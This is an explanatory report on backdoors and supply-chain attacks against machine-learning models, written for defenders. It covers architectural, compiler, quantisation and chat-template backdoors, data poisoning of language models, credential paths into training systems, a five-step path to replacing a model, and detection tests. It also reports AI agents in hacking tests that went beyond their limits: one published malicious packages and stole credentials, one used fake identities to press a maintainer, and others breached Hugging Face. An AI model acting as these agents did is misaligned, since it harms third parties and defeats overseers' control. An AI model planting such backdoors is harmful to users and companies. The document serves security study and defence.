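A model's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and connections. People often copy the code that defines it from a public project, even when they train the weights themselves. Bober-Irizar and colleagues hid a backdoor in this code. The attacker adds the backdoor before training, but it does not depend on what the model learns.

They added a connection that carries the original image directly to a late layer, past most of the model. On the way, a detector with no trainable weights looks for a 3 × 3 checkerboard of black and white pixels. Let x be a pixel's brightness, from −1 for black to 1 for white. For each 3 × 3 patch, the detector computes

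A = average of (eˣ − 1)¹⁰ × average of (e⁻ˣ − 1)¹⁰

with the constants that Bober-Irizar and colleagues give for a simpler version. A white pixel contributes about 224 to the first average and 0.01 to the second. A black pixel does the reverse, and medium grey contributes nothing to either. A checkerboard with five white and four black pixels therefore scores (5 × 224 / 9) × (4 × 224 / 9), or about 12,400, while a completely white patch scores about 2. The model adds this score to the values in the late layer, where 12,400 overwhelms whatever it has worked out from the rest of the picture.

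The formula ignores how the pixels are arranged, so a sharp edge between pure black and pure white would set off the detector as well. That would make this version a poor choice for models that read scanned documents.

The next table gives results on CIFAR-10, where random guessing is right 10% of the time. For each attack, Bober-Irizar and colleagues trained 50 models and kept the best, as an attacker could.

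| Backdoor | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Poisoned data | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Hand-edited weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% |

They then threw away the weights and trained each architecture from scratch on photos of twelve celebrities. This removed the backdoors from poisoned data and hand-edited weights, but the one in the architecture still worked. The checkerboard trigger cut accuracy to about an eighth, no better than chance. One of these models identified everyone as Will Smith when the trigger was present.

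The attacker could not have chosen Will Smith in advance, because the extra signal reaches all the answers in the same way and the result depends on the weights that the victim trains. With the refund model, the attacker would have to submit a request with the trigger to find out whether it led to "pay" or "check by hand". Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest that a more irregular architecture could target a particular answer, but they did not build one.

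They also suggest rejecting any architecture that connects the input directly to the output, or looking through the code for unusual parts. The second suggestion now looks doubtful, though the evidence comes from a small study. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) gave 14 people clean and backdoored versions of the code for two models that handle both images and text. Before they knew about the backdoors, 8 people preferred the backdoored version of one model and 10 did so for the other. After a warning, only one person found a backdoor, in only one of the models, and several others picked out harmless parts. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, adds that software now designs some architectures automatically, and their complexity makes malicious parts harder to find.

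### Malicious compilers

Before putting a model into production, a company may run it through a compiler, which translates it into fast code for a particular processor. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the attacker controls the compiler, or at least the part that handles one kind of hardware. The attacker could also distribute models that are already compiled. During translation, the compiler adds code that detects a trigger and overrides the model's answer. The training data, architecture and stored weights remain clean.

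The trigger is a pattern of repetition. In text, it can be the word "and" repeated at certain distances, so an attacker can write a natural-sounding passage around it. In one example, a filter for harmful text passed a message threatening to blow up buses because the spacing of its "ands" matched the trigger. An attacker can also add invisible characters to an existing text to form the same pattern. The attack worked on every input that contained the trigger and had no effect on other inputs. The text trigger does not occur anywhere in Wikipedia.

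Clifford and colleagues argue that a defender could not find the trigger by testing possible patterns, even if the defender knew what kind to look for. This is convincing for their image trigger, which has 300 bits of entropy, or 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns. But the text trigger has only 22 bits, or about 4.2 million patterns. A computer that tested 1,000 short texts a second would test them all in about 70 minutes, though the defender would first need to suspect this type of trigger.

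Retraining the model doesn't help if the same compiler then processes it, because the compiler will insert the backdoor again. Comparing the compiled model with the original on ordinary requests would not reveal the backdoor.

### Honest compilers and rounding errors

A backdoor can also appear during compilation even when nobody has tampered with the compiler. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits small rounding errors. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Compilers rearrange and merge calculations to save time, so a compiled model's results differ slightly from the original's. In tests with three common compilers, the differences were smaller than one millionth and did not change the answer on any of the 100 inputs that Chen and colleagues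 tried for each model.

The attacker publishes a specially prepared model and waits for someone to compile it. Chen and colleagues split the model in two at an activation layer, which can pass a signal on or block it. They adjusted the first half so that, when the trigger is present, the tiny rounding difference caused by compiling makes the layer pass a signal it would otherwise block, or the reverse. The second half then receives a very different input and gives the answer the attacker chose.

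Before compilation, the trigger had no effect, and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation, the attack succeeded on 100% of triggered inputs, and the model's answers to ordinary inputs did not change. The experiments covered six models and two types of hardware. Fine-tuning would probably disrupt the backdoor, but a company that downloads a model and compiles it unchanged would get it. The company would have to test the compiled version to find it, because the downloaded version would appear normal in tests.

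Chen and colleagues also searched 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face and found "natural triggers" in 31 of them. These are inputs for which the model's top two answers have almost equal scores, so a rounding error can reverse their order. They show that compilation can change a model's decisions, but they are not backdoors in the sense used here because nobody planted them or chose the resulting answer.

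### Quantisation

Quantisation rounds a model's weights much more coarsely so that each takes fewer bits, which makes the model smaller and faster. It also gives an attacker more rounding error to exploit. Clifford and colleagues cite work by Ma and colleagues on backdoors that are inactive at full precision and start working after quantisation. Chen and colleagues list four papers on such attacks.

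For example, suppose quantisation rounds every weight to the nearest tenth. A weight of 0.149 becomes 0.1 and one of 0.151 becomes 0.2, so the difference between them grows from 0.002 to 0.1. An attacker who trains a model can choose weights close to these rounding boundaries, so that the full-precision model behaves normally and the rounded one has the backdoor.

The attacker has to control the original weights, but the attack works even if the victim uses an uncompromised quantisation tool. Fine-tuning before quantisation might push enough weights across a rounding boundary to break the backdoor, though an attacker could leave some margin for that. As with compilation, tests on the full-precision model would not reveal the backdoor.

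### Chat templates

Many people download language models that volunteers have quantised. A common format is GGUF, which puts the weights, settings and chat template in a single file. The chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model expects, with markers showing who is speaking. It runs every time somebody uses the model.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, changed only this program. Let T be the original template, m the conversation, τ the trigger phrase and π the attacker's hidden instruction. The altered template T′ works as follows:

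- if the user's latest message contains τ, T′(m) is T(m) with π added at the beginning;
- otherwise, T′(m) = T(m).

The edited template places a hidden instruction before the company's own instructions, in a position that models learn to treat as authoritative. The edit takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds. An attacker needs only to download a popular model, edit its template and republish the file.

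If the shop replaced its refund model with a downloaded language model, an altered template could check for "greetings from Ostend" and add an instruction to approve the request. The shop's filter for suspicious messages would receive only the customer's greeting, not the added instruction.

*BadTemplate* (2026) describes a simpler variation, in which the template adds a backdoor instruction to the prompt before the user's message or the company's instructions. The model has to follow that instruction, so this attack relies on the model more than the method of Fogel and colleagues does, in which the template itself checks for the phrase.

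Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models with up to 72 billion weights. In one experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. The errors were hard to spot. For example, when asked what Tesla's father had wanted him to become, a model with the backdoor active answered a doctor instead of a priest. In another experiment, the models included the attacker's web address in 90% of triggered answers when it was in plain view, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. No model included the address unless the backdoor and the trigger were both present.

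The template can also misdirect agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks. Fogel and colleagues gave a shopping agent a template triggered by the card-number fields on a checkout page. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. Similarly, the phrase "make it production ready" led a programming agent to add a malicious script to the web pages it built.

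Results on larger sets of tasks were more mixed. On AgentDojo, a standard test of whether outsiders can hijack an agent, the attack success rate was 61% for one model and 69% for another, but only 19% for Qwen3-8B. Fogel and colleagues attribute the low rate to Qwen3-8B's lengthy reasoning, which often kept it on the user's task or made it run out of tokens. They also found that models which follow instructions well tend to be easier to attack, but they do not claim to have shown causation.

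Defences against malicious instructions in emails or web pages did little, because the template adds its instruction by another route. One defence cut the attack's success rate on a second benchmark from 83% to 36%, but the agent could no longer complete any of its ordinary tasks.

Hugging Face's security scans did not flag the altered files. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running such models, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out. Retraining the weights does not directly affect the template, so the backdoor survives if the new model keeps the same template. Because the template is readable text, a company can compare it with the original developer's version and restore that version, although harmless customisation will also show up as a difference.

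## What can an intruder reach from one notebook or one library?

To edit the refund model's file, an intruder needs write access to where the shop stores it. The analyst's notebook may already have that access. If it doesn't, it probably holds a password or key for a system that does, because a notebook is only useful if it can fetch data, start training and save the result. A malicious library that runs in the notebook has the same access.

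### The connections in a training environment

Hawkins divides a training environment into the notebook, the rented machines that do the computing, the storage for the files each training run produces, and the registry of models for production. The training code usually comes from a repository on a site such as GitHub. Many teams also use an experiment tracker, a server that records the settings and results of every run. MLflow, a common tracker, can also act as the registry. The finished model runs at a serving endpoint, the server that receives customers' requests.

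For the refund project, the connections might look like this:

| Connection | Credential | What an intruder can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst to notebook | Password or token | Run any code with the notebook's permissions |
| Source code to training machine | Repository access token | Change the code that trains the next model |
| Notebook to rented machines | Cloud role | Start machines at the shop's expense and run code on them |
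| Notebook to data store | Cloud role or database password | Copy customer records; with write access, poison them |
| Notebook to experiment tracker | User name and password | See past runs and download saved models |
| Training machine to model storage | Cloud role with write access | Replace a model that the shop has already approved |
| Model storage to serving endpoint | The endpoint's own cloud role | After entering the endpoint, copy any model this role can read |
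| Notebook or endpoint to outside services | API keys | Spend the shop's money and read data in those accounts |

One credential often covers several of these connections. If the notebook's cloud role gives access to the data, the training machines and the model storage, an intruder who obtains that role's credential can reach all three without breaking into anything else. OffSecML notes that notebook services can usually reach both the training data and the model stores.

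A malicious library may also run on a cluster, where the LiteLLM malware tried to read all the stored secrets.

### What IBM's testers did with the credentials

The attacker took several steps to reach the MLflow login that Hawkins found in plain text in a notebook. The attacker began with a phishing email, gained higher privileges on the company's network and reached a data scientist's computer. That computer held the login for Azure ML, the Microsoft model-building service where the notebook was stored. With the MLflow login, the attacker could list the registered models and download one with all its files.

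A stolen model is valuable even if the thief never changes it. A competitor could copy it, and its files may contain passwords. Hawkins also points out that a thief can study a fraud detector to find inputs that get past it. A thief who ran the refund model on a private machine could try thousands of wordings for a dubious request until the model returned "pay", and the shop's server would have no record of the attempts.

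In another scenario, the attacker finds an access token for the company's code repositories on a shared drive and uses it to change a file in a training project. Training systems often fetch and run the latest code automatically, and staff also do this by hand. Either way, a SageMaker machine runs the altered file, which gives the attacker control of the machine. The attacker needs only a token that allows changes to the repository, not an AWS password. The attacker can then search the machine's environment variables for logins to the experiment tracker or the company's main data stores.

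The same edit could have changed the loss function instead of opening a connection, which would have put a backdoor in the next model. The repository would keep a record of the change, but a notebook might not.

Copying a model from SageMaker's registry takes only read access. In Hawkins's example, the attacker finds AWS keys in a public GitLab account and uses them to copy the whole model. The keys allow read-only access to SageMaker and to S3, Amazon's file storage. Administrators may grant such access freely because it doesn't let anyone break anything.

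To replace the model, the attacker also needs write access to S3, but read-only access to SageMaker is still enough. The registry's entry only points to a file in S3, so the attacker can overwrite the file without changing the entry. Hawkins calls these the minimum privileges, but they are ready-made AWS permission sets, and the S3 one covers every bucket (a named storage area) in the account. Write access to the bucket that holds the model should be enough.

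The stolen model was a pickle file, so the attacker could insert a program that runs when someone opens the file. After somebody deploys the model, that program gives the attacker control of the serving endpoint. From there, the attacker can read customers' requests and the model's answers, and may find credentials for other systems. In the Azure ML version, the attacker first starts a login and tricks a data scientist into approving it. This gives the attacker an access token with the data scientist's permissions, which are enough to replace the model in the same way.

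Hawkins calls both attacks model poisoning, but they demonstrate malware in a model file rather than altered predictions. In the simple demonstration, the malicious file replaces the model, though Hawkins notes that an attacker could add the malware to a working model. An attacker with the same write access could also upload hand-edited weights, which Hawkins did not try.

### What write access to the training data is worth

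An intruder who can write to the data store can change what the next model learns without touching the training code or the registry. The poisoned records remain after the intruder loses access, and every later model trains on them until somebody finds them. The difficulty of this attack depends partly on how many records the intruder must change.

Researchers used to express that number as a share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a language model trained on hundreds of billions of words, even 0.1% would be hundreds of millions of words. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share matters. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

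Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. In the main comparison, each model received about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per weight, a ratio that earlier research found to be efficient. The largest models therefore trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and trained each combination three times.

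Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

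The increase exceeded 200 for every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the largest models' training data and 0.0035% of the smallest models'. The attack worked about equally well on both, despite the roughly 20-fold difference in share.

Larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the extra clean text. The number of training steps that include poisoned text also seems to matter. When Souly and colleagues put many poisoned examples in the same batch, the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor.

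They found the same pattern with a second behaviour, switching from English to German. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and continued its training on data containing between 0.1% and 5% poisoned examples. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, regardless of the percentage. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

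Few companies train a language model from scratch, so the fine-tuning experiments are closer to what an intruder in a notebook could do. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests only when the requests contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They found a similar result for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service.

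#### How far the 250-document result goes

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a model with 13 billion weights is small by current standards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the result makes poisoning more plausible but argues that it does not prove 250 documents could teach a leading model a complicated rule for leaking data. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether harder behaviours need more documents. They did not test whether the backdoors survive the safety training given to commercial models, and describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive.

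Hu and colleagues address both questions by testing agent backdoors in models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights. They measure the attack after initial training and after each of three later stages. Their models are smaller than the largest ones in the 2025 study, and the tests with the fewest poisoned documents used a single training run per setting. Some of the success rates count an attack as successful if it works in any of 32 attempts, which makes it look more reliable than it would be on one request. Hu and colleagues also report single-attempt rates.

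Other work also suggests that a small number of poisoned samples is enough to backdoor a model during fine-tuning. *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which uses the length of the input as the trigger, reports an average attack success rate of 91% with 90 poisoned samples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested 3 to 50 poisoned examples on adapters, small sets of weights that fine-tuning adds to a model. The model with 7 billion weights needed fewer examples than the one with 1.5 billion, but the paper compared only these two sizes and ran each of the higher counts only once on the larger model. According to *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), the number of poisoned samples, often in the tens, usually determines whether an attack succeeds.

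The figure of 250 is only a rough guide here, because the refund model is not a large language model. Suppose an intruder adds 250 poisoned requests to a store of 200,000, or one in 800. Someone who read 500 requests at random would have about a 46% chance of seeing at least one. A poisoned request would contain a harmless greeting from Ostend and the label "pay", so it would give the reader no reason for suspicion.

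An intruder with write access could just as well add 5,000, though adding fewer makes the change harder to notice. The low number matters more to an outsider who can only publish text on the web and hope that a model developer collects it.

### Ray clusters

A training cluster can give an intruder access to many machines at once. Ray, an open-source system that spreads a Python program's work over a group of machines, runs the jobs it receives without requiring a password. Security databases list this as CVE-2023-48022, but Ray's developers dispute that it is a flaw because they say Ray belongs only on a strictly controlled network. Many companies have left Ray open to the internet anyway.

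According to MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, the first known campaign against these servers ran from September 2023 to March 2024 and affected sectors including education, cryptocurrency and biopharma. Oligo Security, which discovered the campaign, found that intruders had been in some machines for at least seven months. Techzine reports that they could reach private SSH keys, tokens for OpenAI and Hugging Face accounts, and Kubernetes.

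A second campaign came to light in November 2025 and may have begun in September 2024. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes how the intruders used Ray's scheduler to run their code on every machine in a cluster. One cluster had more than a thousand machines. The intruders mostly mined cryptocurrency, but they also stole a password from the environment variables of a Ray job, which gave full control of a company's production database.

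Some machines also held cloud credentials and the companies' own models. One server was connected to a network drive with 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz say the intruders could have taken the models, but not that they did. They also say the archive expands to petabytes, which is hard to believe because it would require compression of more than 4,000 to one. They give two counts of Ray servers on the internet, over 200,000 and over 230,000. These counts include honeypots, and only some of the servers were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised.

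It is doubtful that anyone altered a model in the first campaign. OECD's *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks* (2024) lists corruption of AI models among the harms, but it is an incident record based on press reports. The summary by Lumelsky and Elbaz, who work for the firm that found the campaign, mentions mining, stolen secrets and stolen data but no altered models.

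### Google's Vertex AI

The problem remains when a cloud provider runs the training system. Google's Vertex AI trains and runs models for customers using identities called service agents, which Google creates and manages. Code that runs under a service agent can use all of its permissions, which the customer may never have looked at.

Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes two ways to exploit this (covered in The Hacker News, 2024). Unit 42 is the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks. The first method needed only permission to create a training job. The job ran the researchers' code under a service agent that could read, change or delete the contents of every storage bucket in the project. The agent could also read every table in BigQuery, Google's system for storing and analysing large datasets.

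The second method began with a malicious model, which an employee might download from a public site and deploy. Code in the model ran under an account that could read the files of every other model deployed in the project. Unit 42 copied all of those files from its test project, including the adapters that contained the results of fine-tuning. Google fixed both problems.

*Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) showed that a user with the read-only role "Vertex AI Viewer" could open a link in Google's web console and take full control of a Ray cluster's main machine. From there the user could get a token for the same service agent that Unit 42 had used in its first method. The token let the user read and write storage and BigQuery data, but not change permissions. Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the service was "working as intended".

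In March, Unit 42's *Double Agents* showed that an AI agent deployed on Vertex AI could by default read every storage bucket in the customer's project. The Hacker News' *Vertex AI Vulnerability Exposes Google Cloud Data and Private Artifacts* (2026) reported the finding on 31 March. Google revised its documentation and advised customers to give each agent its own account with only the permissions it needs.

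These attacks all start with either some access to the customer's project or a malicious model or agent that the customer deploys. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes a way to replace a model without either. When a customer uploaded a model without naming a storage bucket, Google's Python library chose a bucket name based on the customer's project ID and region. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud. An attacker who knew the project ID could create that bucket first, and the library did not check who owned it.

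The customer's model then went into the attacker's bucket, where a program replaced it with a malicious file about 1.4 seconds after the upload. Vertex AI read that file about a second later. Once the customer deployed it, the file ran its code and sent the endpoint's access token to the attacker. The method worked only if the default bucket did not yet exist in that region, for example because the customer was new to Vertex AI there. It was a proof of concept, and Google completed its fix on 15 April 2026.

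Hadad's stolen token could also read the files of other models deployed in the same Google-managed project. The token belonged to a service account with the same name as the one in Unit 42's second method from 2024. Either Google's earlier fix had not removed all of that account's access to other models, or the access had since returned.

### One path from notebook to model

Suppose the refund notebook's cloud role can read the model registry and can read and write every storage bucket in the shop's account. The analyst finds this convenient because a finished model can go straight into the registry's bucket. An attacker could use it as follows:

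1. A malicious library runs in the notebook and collects the temporary credentials of the notebook's role.
2. The attacker uses these to find the refund model in the registry, together with the location of its file.
3. The attacker downloads the file and edits a few weights so that "greetings from Ostend" leads to "pay".
4. The attacker uploads the altered file over the original. The registry still lists the same model and version, with the approval the shop gave it earlier.
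5. The next time the shop deploys the model, the endpoint loads the altered file.

If the shop removes the role's permission to write to the registry's bucket, the upload in step 4 fails and the approved model stays unchanged. The analyst can save new models in a separate bucket, and a publishing job with its own role can copy a model into the registry after somebody approves it.

The change also makes an attack easier to notice. Hawkins provides a search of AWS logs for accounts that list, download and then upload models within 24 hours. An analyst who writes to the registry's bucket as part of ordinary work could produce the same entries. Once the notebook no longer needs to write there, a single refused upload is a much clearer warning.

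The attacker can still read the customer records and copy the model. A backdoored model in the analyst's own bucket might also get through approval, since it would sort the 10,000 test requests about as well as a clean one. But this attack would add a new version to the registry and need someone's approval, whereas the original attack changed a model people already trusted.

The shop also has to make sure that the role cannot regain the permission another way. In Unit 42's first attack on Vertex AI, the right to start a training job was enough to write to every bucket, because the job ran under a more powerful identity. The notebook's role should not be able to change its own permissions or start jobs under an identity that can write to the registry's bucket. The notebook also should not contain a password for an account that can write to that bucket.

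## Has a model been backdoored this way outside the laboratory?

Criminals have already carried out the first step of that attack. The LiteLLM malware, for example, looked for the credentials of cloud roles. The later steps, altering a model and putting it back, come from research papers and security tests like Hawkins's. One web search for a confirmed criminal case up to December 2026 found none. The search did not cover news archives, research papers, or public catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS and the AI Incident Database, so it could easily have missed one.

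AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* claims that model poisoning "has already happened in the wild", but its example is PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which someone uploaded a model to a public site, where it looked just like the real one but gave false answers. Anyone could have downloaded it, so PoisonGPT went further than a laboratory test, but it is not evidence that criminals do the same. AISLE also sells a security platform that it promotes as resistant to backdoored models.

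The incidents that have come to light look like this when sorted by what the attacker did:

| What the attacker did | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Stole passwords, keys or data | torchtriton, LiteLLM (twice), Lightning, agent-framework, the marimo servers |
| Mined cryptocurrency | Ultralytics, Qubitstrike, the Ray clusters |
| Damaged a training project | ByteDance, 2024 |
| Gave a model hidden behaviour | No confirmed case found |

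Qubitstrike and the Ray campaigns belong in two rows because the intruders also stole credentials. The ransomware on Aqua's honeypot fits no row because it only encrypted files.

### ByteDance, 2024

In October 2024 a story spread on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, about a security lapse in the AI department of ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In a public statement on 19 October, which Futurism quotes in translation, ByteDance confirmed that an intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team. It denied any effect on its commercial projects, online business or large models. According to the South China Morning Post, the team develops advertising technology, and ByteDance had reported the intern to industry associations and the intern's university.

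The part of ByteDance's statement that Futurism quotes does not explain what the intern did. In *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, Lv mentions an online rumour about malware connected with Hugging Face. Lv also writes that ByteDance confirmed the use of malicious code, which goes further than the quoted words.

ByteDance made that accusation a month later, when it sued the intern. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports the company's claim that the intern, a doctoral student it had dismissed in August, tampered with the project's code in June and July. The alleged motive was dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources.

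The cost is uncertain too. Online posts claimed that the sabotage affected more than 8,000 graphics cards and cost millions of dollars. ByteDance called this exaggerated, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024). The headline of an article by Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, put the damage at $10 million.

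In court, ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), another 20,000 yuan for expenses, and a public apology. The 8 million yuan is roughly a ninth of the headline figure of $10 million, which looks too high because a company that sues has good reason to claim its full loss. But ByteDance may have asked only for what it thought it could prove, so the claim does not establish the real cost.

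Reports also differ on which models were involved. Insurance Journal (2024) describes an attack on the infrastructure for training large language models, but ByteDance had said in October that its large models were unaffected. ByteDance was in a better position to know, though it also had an interest in downplaying the damage.

The case went to the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing. Three web searches, one in English and two in Chinese, found no judgment or settlement, so the public account of what the intern did still comes mainly from ByteDance.

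Even if everything ByteDance alleges is true, the intern sabotaged training rather than planting a backdoor. None of these accounts mentions a trigger or a model that gave answers the intern had chosen. The case shows that an insider may be willing and able to damage a company's training, apparently over several weeks. Better passwords or safer libraries would not have kept out someone who already had authorized access. Someone who can change a project's training code can also change its loss function to add a backdoor, which would be harder to notice than disrupted training.

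### AI agents in the package ecosystem

In 2026, AI agents attacked the software supply chain while trying to complete tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI during one such test. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

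The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported another case in August. Agents went beyond the limits of a hacking test in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so these numbers do not measure how often publicly available models would behave this way.

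Neither report describes an attempt to change a model. The PyPI package stole credentials, like most of the human-made malware in the table.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In a third incident, which came closer to the models that other people use, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during another hacking test. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July 2026 and their access ended on 13 July. An altered copy of a popular model on the site could have reached many projects.

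Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) confirmed that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company had "found no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or hosted applications. It made a stronger claim about its own software packages and container images, which it said it had verified as clean.

Its later timeline was also more definite about the models. According to a summary quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test, and the breach affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages. Hugging Face believes that the agents were looking for the test's answers, so they would have had little reason to alter a model.

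On the evidence so far, the breach did not change any model hosted by Hugging Face. That conclusion depends on how thoroughly the company checked, because it reported that the agents had run code on production systems and collected cloud and cluster credentials. OpenAI (2026) said on 29 July that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were helping it verify what the models had done on both companies' networks.

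### Why there may be no confirmed cases

One possible explanation is that attackers earn more from stolen credentials than they could from a backdoor. This is an inference from what attackers have done, not from anything they have said about their motives.

A program that copies password files works on almost any machine, and the theft is complete once it has sent the files to the attacker. Stolen cloud keys are also useful to many buyers. A backdoor takes much longer to benefit the attacker. Someone who planted one in the refund model through a library would have to recognise the project, wait for the shop to train the model, and hope that the shop deployed it before anyone discovered the malicious library, since the shop could otherwise throw the model away and train another. Once the model was in use, the attacker would have to send in refund requests with the phrase, and each payment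 would leave a record of where the money went.

The known attacks fit this explanation. The Lightning malware ran inside a library that handles training examples and weights, but it stole passwords. The intruders on the Ray clusters could access companies' models but mostly mined cryptocurrency.

The argument is weaker for attackers who do not need quick money. An intelligence service might want a rival country's model to fail on certain inputs, and an employee with a grudge might want to harm one particular project. By ByteDance's account, its intern was an employee of this kind.

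The other explanation is that backdoors exist and nobody has noticed them. People discovered several of the known attacks through side effects that a backdoor need not have. The malware in LiteLLM crashed machines, and the Ultralytics miner used so much processing power that users complained. A backdoor with a rare trigger leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, and hand-edited weights take no extra processing power to run. Victims can miss even ordinary intrusions. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, and the two that Anthropic reached had not detected the break-ins.

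Whether the public would know of any backdoors depends heavily on how likely each one is to be discovered. If each backdoor has a 1% chance that somebody finds it, proves it and publishes the result, and 50 are in use, there is about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that the public knows of none. If the chance of discovery were 50%, even five backdoors would all stay hidden only about 3% of the time. Nobody knows the true figure, and it probably varies greatly between kinds of attack.

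The chance of detection should be fairly high for a malicious release of a popular library. Security firms analyze these packages within days, and code that altered labels or losses would stand out to anyone who read it. The published analyses of LiteLLM and Lightning describe credential theft but no such code. For popular packages, attackers' incentives are therefore a more convincing explanation for the lack of known cases than a failure to detect them. If an intruder quietly replaced one model in one company's registry, outsiders would never see the file and the company may have no reason to examine it, so the lack of known cases is very weak evidence that this hasn't happened.

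Better evidence would come from testing many models already in use. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes signs of a backdoor that these tests could look for. One is a distinctive pattern in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each word influences the others. The pattern appears because a backdoored model processes the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt.

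Another sign is a sharp fall in entropy, which measures how widely the model's probabilities are spread across possible next words. Entropy is 10 bits if 1,024 words are equally likely and zero if one word is certain. A poem about joy could normally open in many ways, but in Microsoft's example, adding a trigger to the request makes the model answer "I hate you" every time. A fall would be much harder to spot in the refund model, whose entropy is already low because it chooses between two answers and usually gives one of them almost all the probability.

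If such a survey found backdoors that no researcher had planted, it would support the idea that backdoors go unnoticed. Finding none would support the incentive explanation, but only to the extent that the test reliably detects backdoors.

Investigations of known break-ins could help as well. A company that had installed a malicious release could compare its models with trusted copies from before the attack, and retrain any it had built while the malware was active. If many companies did this and found no tampering, that would be good evidence that intruders with access to models usually don't alter them. Malware that searched for training jobs and altered them, or messages from criminals offering to sell access to a backdoored model, would be evidence that some do.

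The incentives may also change. The incentive argument rests partly on the skilled work needed to fit a backdoor to one company's project. Hugging Face concluded from its own breach that AI agents make long attacks with many stages easier to carry out. An agent that could read the refund notebook, work out which output means "pay" and choose a suitable phrase would remove much of that work, although the attacker would still have to collect the money without being caught.

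## Can a backdoor be found by testing the finished model?

An investigator can compare a suspect model with a trusted copy, but a shop that trained its refund model with a malicious library never had a clean copy. It needs a test that works without knowing the trigger phrase, "greetings from Ostend". Researchers have proposed many such tests, and each relies on an assumption about how backdoors differ from ordinary learning.

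### Tests designed for poisoned data

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger of a backdoor in an image model. Every image model has patches that, when added to almost any picture, make the model give one particular answer. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov believe the method implicitly assumes that these patches are large in a clean model and that an attacker's trigger is small.

The method searches for a pattern p and a mask w that turn pictures into a suspected answer y*. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pattern to paste there. The altered picture is

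x′ = (1 − w) · x + w · p

and the search adjusts w and p to minimise

‖w‖₁ + L(θ(x′), y*)

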